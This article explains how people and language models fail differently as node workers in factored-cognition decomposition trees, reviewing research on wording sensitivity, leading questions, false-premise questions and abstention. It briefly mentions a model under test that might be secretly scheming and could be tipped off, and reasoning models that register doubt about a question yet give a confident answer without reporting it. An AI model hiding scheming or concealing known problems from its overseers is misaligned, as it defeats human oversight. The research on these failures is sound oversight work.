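# How language models and people fail differently as workers in decomposition trees

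## What a node worker does, and why it matters who does it

A decomposition tree is a way to answer a question that is too large for one worker. Someone splits the question into subquestions, splits those again if they are still too large, and gives each piece to a worker who sees little or nothing of the rest. The workers' answers then pass back up the tree and are used to answer the original question. AI safety researchers have run such trees since the late 2010s, first with people as workers and later with language models. People and models make different mistakes, so a tree that works well with one may work badly with the other.

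### From a leaf to the root

A node is a unit of work in the tree, consisting of a single question and limited context. The node worker is the person or model that works on that question. The top node is the root, and its answer is the tree's conclusion. The worker at a parent node asks a subquestion, and the worker at a child node returns a subanswer. A leaf is a node without children.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation that ran many of the early trials, built trees about film reviews. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, gives this example of a root claim: "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." An expert who has read the whole review writes the claim, the subclaims that support it, and a selection of quotes under each subclaim. A different expert adds rebuttal quotes, meant to undermine the steps. The people who judge the tree never read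 the review. With invented subclaims and quotes, and the rebuttals left out, a small tree might look like this:

- Root claim: The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
  - Subclaim A: The reviewer credits the heroine with the decisions that drive the plot.
    - Quote: "every turn in the story is hers"
  - Subclaim B: The reviewer approves of how the film portrays her marriage.
    - Quote: "a marriage of equals, for once"

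Three workers judge it. One reads subclaim A and its quote, and says how likely the subclaim is to be true given the quote. Another does the same for subclaim B. The worker at the root sees the root claim and both subclaims, and says how likely the root claim is, assuming both subclaims hold. Suppose they answer 85%, 70% and 80%, and that any step above 50% counts as valid. Ought used a weakest-link rule, which accepts the root claim only if every step beneath it passes. All three pass here, so the tree's conclusion is that the claim is true. If the worker at B had answered 30%, the conclusion would have flipped, however sure the other two were.

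The worker at the root in this design never learns what the others answered. In many trees, though, the parent receives the subanswers and has to use them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) includes the question of how many cells there are in an adult frog of the species *Paedophryne amauensis*. The parent asks one child for the volume of the frog and another for the volume of one of its cells, then divides. The parent sees only a number from each child, and if one of them confuses cubic millimetres with cubic centimetres, the root answer will be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

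Ought called work like the frog example factored generation, because the workers build an answer out of smaller answers. In factored evaluation, as with the film reviews, someone has already produced the answer and the workers divide the work of checking it. Ought switched its experiments from generation to evaluation in March 2019, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as it is with a Sudoku.

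Both designs depend on isolating context, so a node worker sees only the question and the material that comes with it. In ordinary teamwork, by contrast, everyone at least knows what the project is. Ought (2018) enforced this isolation in software by giving each node a time budget, which the worker could spend or pass on to subquestions, and by capping the number of characters that could enter or leave the node. Isolation lets an inspector see everything the worker was told.

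A worker who sees only quotes from a text may lack the one fact that matters. Ought expressed this in terms of probability. A leaf worker estimates P(S | q), the probability of subclaim S given the quotes q, but answering the root question requires P(S | q, t), where t is the full text. If the reviewer wrote "a marriage of equals, for once" sarcastically, the first probability may be high and the second close to zero, however careful the leaf worker is. A rebuttal quote can correct the estimate, provided that some short passage reveals the sarcasm.

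### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis, which motivated these trials, holds that people can split any cognitive task, recursively, into self-contained subtasks that a person can solve in about ten minutes. "Self-contained" is meant strictly, so a worker could do her share of a physics problem without knowing that it involved physics. The exact time limit matters less. Ought gave players ten minutes each in a relay game on programming problems, and uses fifteen in its standard thought experiment.

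Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and has fifteen minutes of its own, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. With one layer of assistants, the tree contains 101 sessions, or about 25 hours of thought. If every copy also has 100 assistants, the tree contains 10,101 sessions, or about 2,500 hours. That is more than a year of full-time work, though no one in the tree has thought for longer than fifteen minutes.

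Enough labour is therefore easy to find, at least in theory. The hypothesis is uncertain because it also requires that the work can still be done once it is divided. For example, a reader who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually spent weeks on easier problems and built up concepts and hunches along the way. No one in the tree has those weeks, so someone must turn the concepts into explicit questions and answers small enough to pass between strangers. Ought asked which tasks, "if any", would stay out of reach, and a tree could be useful even if it fell well short of "any cognitive task".

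### Why oversight researchers care

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Supervision can also be difficult because of the amount of data involved. In an example from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), a model answers questions from a dataset as large as the web, and a supervisor wants to confirm an answer while looking up very little of the data.

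When no single person can check a piece of work, a decomposition tree might let many people each check a part of it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) applies this idea to a model that drafts statements on behalf of very large groups of citizens. Supervisors would keep dividing the task until a human could reliably oversee each subtask.

Ought tested a small version of this situation in 2019. A judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts had read the whole review, and one gave an honest answer while the other gave a wrong answer designed to sound right. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question opened a new node, where a different judge faced the same choice between an honest and a malicious reply. Nobody could misquote the review. The character limit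 put an ordinary person at the kind of disadvantage to the experts that a human supervisor might one day have to a much more capable machine.

Decomposition is also attractive for questions that have no checkable outcome. A supervisor rating a twenty-year forecast cannot wait for the result, and if she rates it on how convincing it looks, she rewards forecasts for looking convincing. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) argue for supervising the process instead, by having people inspect the assumptions and inferences one by one. Ought's *Factored Cognition* primer treats decomposition as a prerequisite for this, since a supervisor can check a model's reasoning steps only once they are explicit.

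The main objection is that even if every piece is sound, whoever combines the pieces can still reach a badly overconfident conclusion by counting several findings as independent when they all rely on the same assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing oversight protocols may not work for this reason. The paper is about safety assessments of advanced AI, where one wrong conclusion could be disastrous, but a tree of film critics could make the same mistake.

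### From people to models

The first node workers were people because there was no alternative. In 2019, Ought wrote that machine learning could not yet do open-ended reasoning, and said it would gradually automate its participants' work as the technology improved. Ought was already training GPT-2, a small language model of the time, to break questions into subquestions.

Human trees were slow and laborious. One of Ought's trees grew for more than two months, used 195 assignments by 22 people, and never produced an answer at the root. Human trees were also hard to run twice, because a person who has judged one step of a tree may remember it when they see another. Ought had to ask participants whether this had happened and discard the judgments of those who said yes. A model called separately for each node, with no stored memory, does not have this problem.

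By 2023 the organisation was using language models as node workers. The programs that Reppert and colleagues describe could make hundreds or thousands of calls to a model, and their software recorded the input and output of each call. To find which placebo a medical trial used, a program might first find the relevant section of the paper and then extract the answer. If the answer was wrong, a developer could check the record to see whether the search or the extraction had failed, change that step and run everything again, which nobody can do with 22 contractors. The research collective EleutherAI also had GPT-3 do the whole job on a toy problem. The model listed the simpler calculations that a function required and, in separate steps, combined their values.

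Models replaced people as judges for similar reasons. *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on controlling model behaviour, attributes the shift to more capable models and the high cost of human annotation. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as "stand-ins for human judges" even in experiments meant to study how humans could supervise stronger systems.

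Researchers have therefore used people as stand-ins for future models, and they now also use models as stand-ins for people. Either substitution is safe only if people and models make similar errors in the respects that matter to the tree, which needs checking for each task. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) cites a comparison of 11 models on more than 20 sets of human judgments, in which agreement with people varied significantly between sets. Those models are now old, but the variation still suggests that agreement on one task does not guarantee agreement on another. The checks that researchers do run can be small. *MetaSteer*, for example, compared a model with a single human annotator on 50 outputs.

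### The four parts of an error profile

Whether one worker can replace another depends on their error profiles, which cover the rate, direction, sharing and detectability of errors. A person and a model could each get nine leaves in ten right, yet the trees they work in could behave quite differently if their errors differ in the other three respects.

The error rate is how often the worker makes a mistake. A cashier who gives the wrong change to one customer in a hundred has an error rate of 1%.

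Direction is whether a worker's errors tend to fall one way, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy rather than two kilos off either way. In a tree that judges claims, an error is either a false positive, where the tree accepts a false claim, or a false negative, where it rejects a true one. Ought cared most about avoiding false positives. Under a weakest-link rule, a worker who is too generous lets bad arguments through, while a single worker who is too strict can cause the tree to reject a good argument.

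Sharing is the extent to which different workers make the same mistakes. If thirty pupils learn a date from the same misprinted textbook, they will all get it wrong, and so will a vote among them. Ought found that even skilled participants sometimes misread a question, so it gave the same subtask to several people and had them vote. That works to the extent that they misread in different ways. Thirty copies of one model are more likely to share a mistake than thirty strangers are. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI output to be more correlated than human work because of common weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training processes and data. They add that human researchers share biases too, so the difference is one of degree.

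Detectability is how easily someone else notices an error. A reader spots "teh" at a glance but usually can't tell that two digits in a phone number have been swapped. Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons to expect models' errors to be hard to detect. Developers train models on human approval, which tends to leave behind the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Models may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Their example is a research agent that writes a test of whether another model is secretly scheming and saves it as "scheming_test.py", a file name that can tip off the model under test. Their argument concerns AI research in general and gives no measured rate for the small, bounded questions at a leaf.

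It can be worth accepting a worse score on one part to get a better score on another. For example, a parent may do better with a child that fails often but obviously than with one whose failures are rare but look plausible, because the parent can send obvious failures back.

### The stages of work at a node

Error profiles can differ from one stage of the work to the next, so a single comparison of "people" with "models" hides a good deal. A node worker may have to do any of the following:

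1. Read the subquestion, and take from its wording and instructions what the parent wanted to know.
2. Check its premises. "Why does the reviewer dislike the heroine?" has no good answer if he likes her.
3. Weigh the subanswers that children return against what the worker already knows.
4. State a confidence, such as the 70% at subclaim B, that the parent can rely on.
5. Reason from the question and the material to an answer, within the limits of the node.
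6. Move on to another node, and keep earlier answers and habits from colouring the next one.
7. Split a question that is too large, and merge what comes back.

This order is not quite chronological, since a parent has to split a question before it has any subanswers to weigh. A leaf worker does no splitting or merging, and depends on a worker higher in the tree having split the question correctly.

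## Reading the subquestion: wording, framing and instructions

A node worker has to work out what the parent meant by a subquestion before answering it. In conversation, someone who hears "Is it safe?" can ask "Safe for whom?", or remember that the speaker has just mentioned a toddler. In most trees, the worker can't ask the parent or see the earlier context, so she picks a meaning, and the parent may get a sensible answer to a different question from the one he meant.

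The parent's guess about the answer often ends up in the question too. A parent who writes "Does the reviewer admire the heroine?" probably suspects that the reviewer does. If the worker says yes because of that wording, the parent counts a repeat of the original guess as evidence.

The same subquestion can be written in different formats (layout and punctuation) or paraphrased. Its wording can also suggest the answer that the writer expects. An ideal worker's answer would not depend on any of these differences.

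### Formats and paraphrases

Much of the early evidence about models concerns format. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only details such as capital letters, spacing and the mark between a label and its text. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. A format that suited one model did not reliably suit another, so designers could not rely on one format across models.

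Newer models are still sensitive to such changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models from 2025 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on average under the most harmful change of each kind.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other damage to words | 6.49 | 9.32 |
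| Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Paraphrasing the questions hardly affected Claude Opus 4.5's score but lowered GPT-5's by more than five points. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions tidier than the originals. GPT-5 also ran with very little reasoning and would probably do better with more.

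More reasoning may not help much, though. When Romanou and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from damaged words shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a worse result for the 2026 model GPT-5.4. Its thinking mode was about as accurate as its standard mode on clean text, but keyboard typos lowered the thinking mode's accuracy by 14.7 points, the largest drop of any frontier configuration in the comparison. The sample size was only 100. Arithmetic word problems lost the most accuracy and yes/no questions about a passage the least, so typos might do more harm in a tree about frog cells than in one about film reviews. Typos also matter more when people write the subquestions, since models rarely misspell words.

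### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Sclar and colleagues either looked at which permitted option the model gave the highest probability, or checked whether its output began with the exact expected answer. This second check gives no credit to a model that writes "It's the second one" when the answer key has "B". A new format can make such replies more common without making the model worse at the task.

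In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared rigid marking with marking by a second model, which judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. They tested seven models with 12 prompt wordings each. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across wordings under rigid marking, but only 0.005 when the second model marked the answers. On MATH, which consists of mathematics problems, results were also stable when marked by software that recognised equivalent expressions. Hua and colleagues concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of how models are evaluated.

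The artefact of rigid marking can still cause trouble in a tree, because a program that collects subanswers by looking for a letter or a number may discard a correct one in an unexpected form.

Average accuracy can also hold steady while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues had people check the model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 wordings. The model was either right under every wording or wrong under every wording on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and 52% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes.

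They present these figures as evidence of stability, and twelve wordings do give a model many chances to fail. But a parent usually asks a question once, in a single wording, so it doesn't benefit if another wording would have worked. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis covering four models, helps explain the pattern. A given wording helped on some examples and hurt on others, and was rarely the best or worst across all of them. This interaction between wording and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. The gains and losses largely cancel in an average.

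*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that, in the worst cases, paraphrasing changed whether the answer was correct for 23% of questions, and 47% of paraphrase sets produced conflicting answers. So a designer who picks the wording with the best average score still knows fairly little about whether it will work at a particular node.

### Leading questions

People are sensitive to wording too. Over decades of studies, survey researchers have found that respondents tend to agree with a statement when asked whether they agree, and to favour options near the top of a written list. Respondents may also answer differently when asked about "forbidding" something rather than "allowing" it. But people cope well with typos, and even with words whose inner letters are out of order.

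Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models share these habits. They took opinion questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans and made 2,578 pairs, each with an original and a modified version. They expected some modifications to sway people and others, such as typos, to have no effect. Each of nine models answered every question 50 times. One original question asked whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The leading version began "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now", and offered yes or no as answers.

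Leading wording of this kind moved six of the nine models significantly towards agreement. The largest shift was 18.5 points, in a version of Llama 2 called Solar. Two models showed no significant change, and Llama 2 13B moved 11.9 points the other way. Changing the order of options moved three models in the same direction as people and four in the opposite direction. No model matched the human pattern on all five biases in the study.

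Harmless changes also affected answers more than they should have. All nine models changed their answers significantly in response to at least one kind of misspelling. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, leading wording shifted answers by 5.5 points, while scrambling the inner letters of longer words shifted answers to the same questions by 28.7 points. The versions of Llama 2 trained on human feedback were generally less sensitive to the biases than the base versions, but more sensitive to misspellings.

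The comparison has several limits. Tjuatja and colleagues recruited no human participants and took the direction of the human effects from earlier research, so they could not compare the sizes of the effects in people and models. The models they tested are now old. Some question pairs differed in more than the intended change. In one example of the allow/forbid contrast, the original question is about advertisers and the modified version is about employers who track attendance. The questions also concerned opinions, whereas a node worker often has a text she can check.

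Even so, the results suggest that a leading subquestion biases people's answers in a fairly predictable direction. Earlier survey research found that this error is smaller when respondents are confident in their opinions. With models, the direction may depend on which one answers, and Tjuatja and colleagues found no consistent link between the error and the model's uncertainty, so a designer would need to test the particular model. A leading question is still answerable, unlike some false-premise questions, so a worker who notices the hint can set it aside and look at the evidence.

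### Instructions that workers misread or skip

In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) found something closer to the opposite of the common complaint that models read instructions too literally. Their experiment centred on a familiar language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some instructions asked for a different task, and the researchers chose sentences for which the two tasks had opposite answers.

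In one item, the first sentence said that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and the second said that a female rabbit is called a buck. The instruction asked whether the sentences had lots of similar words, so the literal answer is yes, even though the second sentence is false. People tended to answer the question they were asked, while most of the models tended to answer the familiar one. GPT-4 was closer to people overall, but it varied a lot. On one instruction that asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it did the familiar task every time.

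When the instruction was irrelevant, such as a remark about Middle English grammar, both people and models usually did the familiar task.

Decomposition produces many unusual questions. A parent might mean literally to ask whether two quotes describe the same scene, and a worker might instead answer whether they express the same opinion. The models discussed here date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may well follow unusual instructions better. People and models can also differ in how they handle instructions to trade one quality for another, such as completeness for brevity.

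The human participants had probably read the instructions, since Webson and colleagues discarded data from 93 people who finished too quickly. That kind of filter has become less dependable. In *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023) ran nearly the same survey four times on Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, always recruiting US-based workers whose past work had a 95% acceptance rate. They had to discard 2.4% of responses in 2013, 5.2% in 2018, 12.4% in 2019 and 88.8% in 2022.

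Marshall and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to limited English rather than bad faith. Some workers seemed to paste the question into a search engine and copy the results. One worker who was asked about archiving Facebook submitted a passage about an artists' residency at the Internet Archive.

A bad rating is not as easy to spot as an answer like that. Workers in the survey also rated 25 statements on a seven-point scale. In 2013 the average ratings spanned 4.23 points. In 2022, before any data cleaning, they all fell between 4.54 and 5.18, so workers on average mildly agreed with every statement. In the film-review tree, where workers return only a percentage, a crowd that mildly agrees with everything would pass every step.

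Attention checks, which are questions with a known answer that test whether someone is reading, gave little protection against bad responses. Marshall and colleagues discarded 222 responses in 2022, and 69 of those had passed both checks, as had 26 of the 28 good responses. A researcher who relied on the checks alone would have kept 95 responses, most of them bad.

This was one survey on an open marketplace, so its failure rate does not apply to people in general. Recruiting and training workers should help a great deal, although even Ought's skilled participants sometimes misread a question. The study does show that human workers and their error rates vary. The same recruitment rules on the same platform produced a very different workforce nine years later.

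### Whose fault is a misreading?

A wrong answer in a decomposition tree can be the fault of whoever wrote the subquestion as well as whoever read it. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of model capabilities, distinguishes prompt sensitivity from specification fragility. Prompt sensitivity means that a model behaves differently when equivalent tasks differ only in wording or format, while specification fragility means that it may fail when the task description is incomplete or ambiguous. In the second case a better reader may not help, because the question lacks information the reader needs.

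Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *The Communication Bottleneck*, devised a way to separate the writer's errors from the reader's. One model turned an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols. A second model saw only the word problem and tried to recover the expression. Software then checked whether the two expressions were equivalent. The researchers tested every pairing of 16 models on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations each.

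Suppose the expression is A × (B + C), and the writer puts it into words as "The shop received A crates of B apples and C pears." A reader who returns A × B + C has read the sentence reasonably. The writer is at fault for not making clear whether every crate also held C pears.

When a pair failed, Suau and colleagues looked at how all 16 readers had done on the same word problem. They attributed the failure to the writer if no reader had recovered the expression, and to the reader in that pair otherwise. By this rule, at least 73.6% of failures were due to the writer.

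Weak writers account for much of that figure. When the writer was one of the four strongest models, between 60% and 97% of the failures were the reader's fault. The rule may exaggerate the readers' share, however, because the writer of an ambiguous problem escapes blame if even one reader guesses correctly. A parent in a tree would probably blame the writer if 15 out of 16 readers went wrong.

The pairings also show that a good reader can do little with a badly written question. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the problems and the smaller Gemma-3-27B read them, the pair succeeded 64.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, they succeeded 4.4% of the time. The best pair in the study, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, succeeded 92.9% of the time. If a designer has one strong model and one weak one, these results favour having the strong one write the subquestions.

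Part of the difficulty came from ordinary prose. Two mid-sized Qwen3 models recovered 85–88% of expressions from formal notation, but only 51–70% from word problems by the strongest writers. A parent who needs a calculation should therefore send the formula, if the worker can read it. This helps less with a question about a reviewer's attitude, which has no exact notation.

Suau and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes and included no people in either role, so their results don't directly show whether people write clearer subquestions than models do, or read them better. The results do suggest a problem for voting. Some word problems were clear but described the wrong expression, and most readers then agreed on the same wrong answer, so asking more workers would only have made that answer look more reliable.

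### One subquestion in three wordings

Subclaim B of the film-review tree shows how these errors might look at a single node. The subclaim is that the reviewer approves of how the film portrays the heroine's marriage. Suppose the worker sees a longer version of the quote: "a marriage of equals, for once, in a film with no idea what to do with one". The reviewer seems to like the marriage but dislike the film's treatment of it, so the correct answer for the parent is that he disapproves of the portrayal.

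Nobody has run this experiment, so the errors in the table are predictions based on the evidence above and on the expectation that copies of one model will share mistakes.

| Wording | Likely error from a person | Likely error from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: "Does the reviewer approve of how the film portrays the heroine's marriage, disapprove, or give no clear view?" | Skims the quote, stops at "a marriage of equals" and answers "approve" | Usually answers correctly, but may change its answer if the parent rewords the question |
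| Leading: "Wouldn't you agree that the reviewer approves of how the film portrays the heroine's marriage?" | Agrees, especially if unsure what the quote means | May agree, though the strength and even the direction of the effect depend on the model |
| Ambiguous: "Does the reviewer approve of the marriage?" | Takes "the marriage" to mean the relationship and says yes, while a colleague takes it to mean the portrayal and says no | Settles on one meaning, and further copies are likely to settle on the same one |

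The neutral wording is the safest with either kind of worker because it names what the parent wants to know about and lets a worker who cannot tell say so. The remaining human errors come from carelessness, and a second reader has a good chance of catching them.

A "yes" to the leading wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because some workers would have said yes to almost any quote. The parent could ask a different worker the opposite question and see whether she also says yes.

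The ambiguous wording may do the most damage when a model answers the question. Several people might split between yes and no, which would alert the parent to a problem with the question. But if copies of a model answered instead, they might all say yes, and the parent would accept subclaim B based on answers about the relationship. He could have prevented this by adding "how the film portrays" when he wrote the question.

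## Subquestions that have no good answer

A worker can often figure out what a badly worded subquestion means by reading it carefully. When a subquestion has no good answer, the worker also has to tell the parent that the question is at fault.

Trees produce such questions easily because a parent often asks about a text he hasn't seen. Suppose the root question is whether a new drug relieves migraine, and the parent is assessing one clinical trial. He knows many trials give some patients a placebo, a dummy treatment that looks like the drug, so he asks a child "What placebo did the trial use?" But in this trial the comparison patients continued their usual care, so any placebo the child names will be wrong.

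### Four kinds of bad question

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes questions that rest on a false statement, questions that lack a necessary detail and questions with no agreed answer. More detail would make the second kind answerable, but not the third. Nonsensical questions, which combine real terms in a way that means nothing, are a fourth kind. The kinds overlap, but they call for different replies, as these invented questions about the migraine trial show.

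| Kind | Subquestion | What is wrong | Useful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "What placebo did the trial use?" | The trial had no placebo | A correction |
| Underspecified | "What dose did the patients take?" | Two groups took different doses | Both doses, or a request to name the group |
| Unanswerable | "How many patients were still well five years later?" | Nobody followed them up | "Nobody knows" |
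| Nonsensical | "What was the half-life of the control group?" | Drugs have half-lives and groups of patients don't | An explanation of the mix-up |

To send any of these replies, the worker must notice the fault, judge that the parent would want to know about it, and have a reply format that lets her report it. She may skim past the word "placebo" because everything else in the question fits the paper. She may notice the problem but assume that the parent has read another page where the placebo appears, which is reasonable when she sees only a fragment. Or she may want to object, but the form accepts only the name of a substance.

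### Failing to notice

Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* describes the original experiments, in which Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Across four such questions, participants still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. They had the knowledge and permission to object, which suggests that they mostly failed to notice the distortion.

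In a second study, Erickson and Mattson used statements that began with the wrong name, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked whether they were true or false. The error rate was 26.5%. The new version changed both the word order and the type of answer, so it is unclear which change helped. A parent can make both changes by asking a worker to judge the premise as a separate claim.

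*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) comes closest to testing people and models on the same items. It gave ChatGPT and Vicuna 54 trivia sentences from a 2001 experiment on people and allowed them to reply "wrong" if they spotted an error. One item asked for the comic strip in which Snoopy is a black and white cat, although Snoopy is a dog. ChatGPT never objected to the correct sentences and objected to some of those with a closely related wrong word. Both models date from early 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, and trivia questions are not subquestions about a supplied text.

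People and models may also be misled by different sentences. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on three kinds of sentence that mislead people, and none consistently showed the human pattern.

Larger test sets for models came in the early 2020s. CREPE used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, (QA)² used search-engine queries, and FalseQA collected questions with false premises. A similar question is whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds. False premises also occur in questions that aren't meant as tricks. About a quarter of the questions in CREPE had one, according to Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*.

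Models of similar size can differ greatly in how often they make up answers to questions with false premises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions, a rate 42 to 62 percentage points higher than those of three comparable models. It declined to answer only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so a designer who tested it only on answerable questions would have missed the problem.

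### Noticing the fault and answering anyway

Researchers use "abstention" for any reply that declines to answer directly, including one that points out a fault in the question. To measure it, Kirichenko and colleagues combined 20 datasets, including FalseQA and (QA)², that together contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They made some of these questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A parent in a decomposition tree gives its child a similarly incomplete question when it fails to pass on the context.

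The study tested 20 models and used another model to judge whether each reply was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of questions with no good answer on which a model abstained. Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, 71%. Size made little difference, as versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 66%, 64% and 68%. The type of question mattered far more. Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions about unknowable things, but almost never on medical questions with the patient's details removed.

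Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. Reasoning training raised accuracy on answerable questions and lowered abstention on bad ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |

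Recall fell by 24 points on average. The test procedure may account for some of the drop, since the researchers prompted s1.1 to conclude with the words "Final Answer", which do little to encourage a model to say that there is no answer. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that was not given that cue, reached 66% recall, close to the 69% of the non-reasoning GPT-4o.

A separate study suggests that the weakness often lies in what a reasoning model does after it notices the fault. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from school mathematics problems and checked each step of the models' written reasoning for doubt that the problem was solvable.

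| Reasoning model | Voiced doubt while reasoning | Abstained in the end |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| s1.1 32B | 100% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 83.3% | 24.6% |

The models began to doubt the question within the first four steps on average, but they kept going back over it and guessing what the user had meant. Asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and answered 2. Non-reasoning models abstained on 44% to 55% of the altered mathematics problems, with much shorter replies. But o1 abstained slightly more often than any of them, at 55.7%, so reasoning training does not always have this effect.

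The first column of the table probably overstates how much the models understood. Models such as s1.1 express doubts about many things, and when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, they caught more bad questions but also raised more false alarms. Even so, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to say so. A parent who receives only the subanswer doesn't see the doubts expressed in the reasoning.

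Both groups of researchers suspect the cause is training that rewards a definite, correct answer. Fan and colleagues add that people would quickly question such problems, but they tested no people, and the Moses illusion is a reason to doubt their claim.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than their ordinary versions, relative to how well they answered. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and rewarding them for efficient reasoning improved their abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model with three billion parameters to abstain and explain what was missing, and it matched or beat much larger models without this training.

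BullshitBench v2 is the widest comparison of how 2026 models handle nonsensical questions. Its 100 questions use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and three judge models grade the replies. Arena reports that the rate of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each reached 48%, and GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large came last. More reasoning did not reliably raise the rate, and in several model families it lowered the rate. Newer models do not always do better either. According to the May 2026 changelog of petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 questions.

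These scores should be read with caution because the top-ranked model was also one of the three judges, and the judges agreed only about 80% of the time. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* also points out that the benchmark measures how models respond to nonsense rather than whether they detect it. About 6% of the replies in the worst category contained explicit signs that the model had noticed. However, a worker who notices the nonsense but answers as if the question made sense is no more useful to the parent than one who doesn't notice.

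### Forms that leave no room for "don't know"

People also answer when they should not, and survey researchers have studied this by asking about things that don't exist or that almost nobody has heard of. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) found that a significant minority of the British public would evaluate policy issues that the researchers had invented. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) reviews such studies and reports rates of 10–15% for the British public, 30–50% in earlier American telephone surveys, and around 70% in one recent study.

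People's answers to these questions can lean one way, whereas random answers from a large group would split evenly and might alert the parent to a problem. In a well-known American case from 1980, about two-thirds of the opinions on an obscure "Agricultural Trade Act" were favourable. One explanation is that respondents guessed what the act was from its name and judged their guess. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* found that people also searched the wording of the question for clues when asked about the USA Patriot Act, a real law they knew little about. Andersen and colleagues object that lazy habits, such as agreeing with whatever comes up, would also produce a lopsided result. On either account, people can make the same error about something that doesn't exist, and a vote would then make the error look like a finding.

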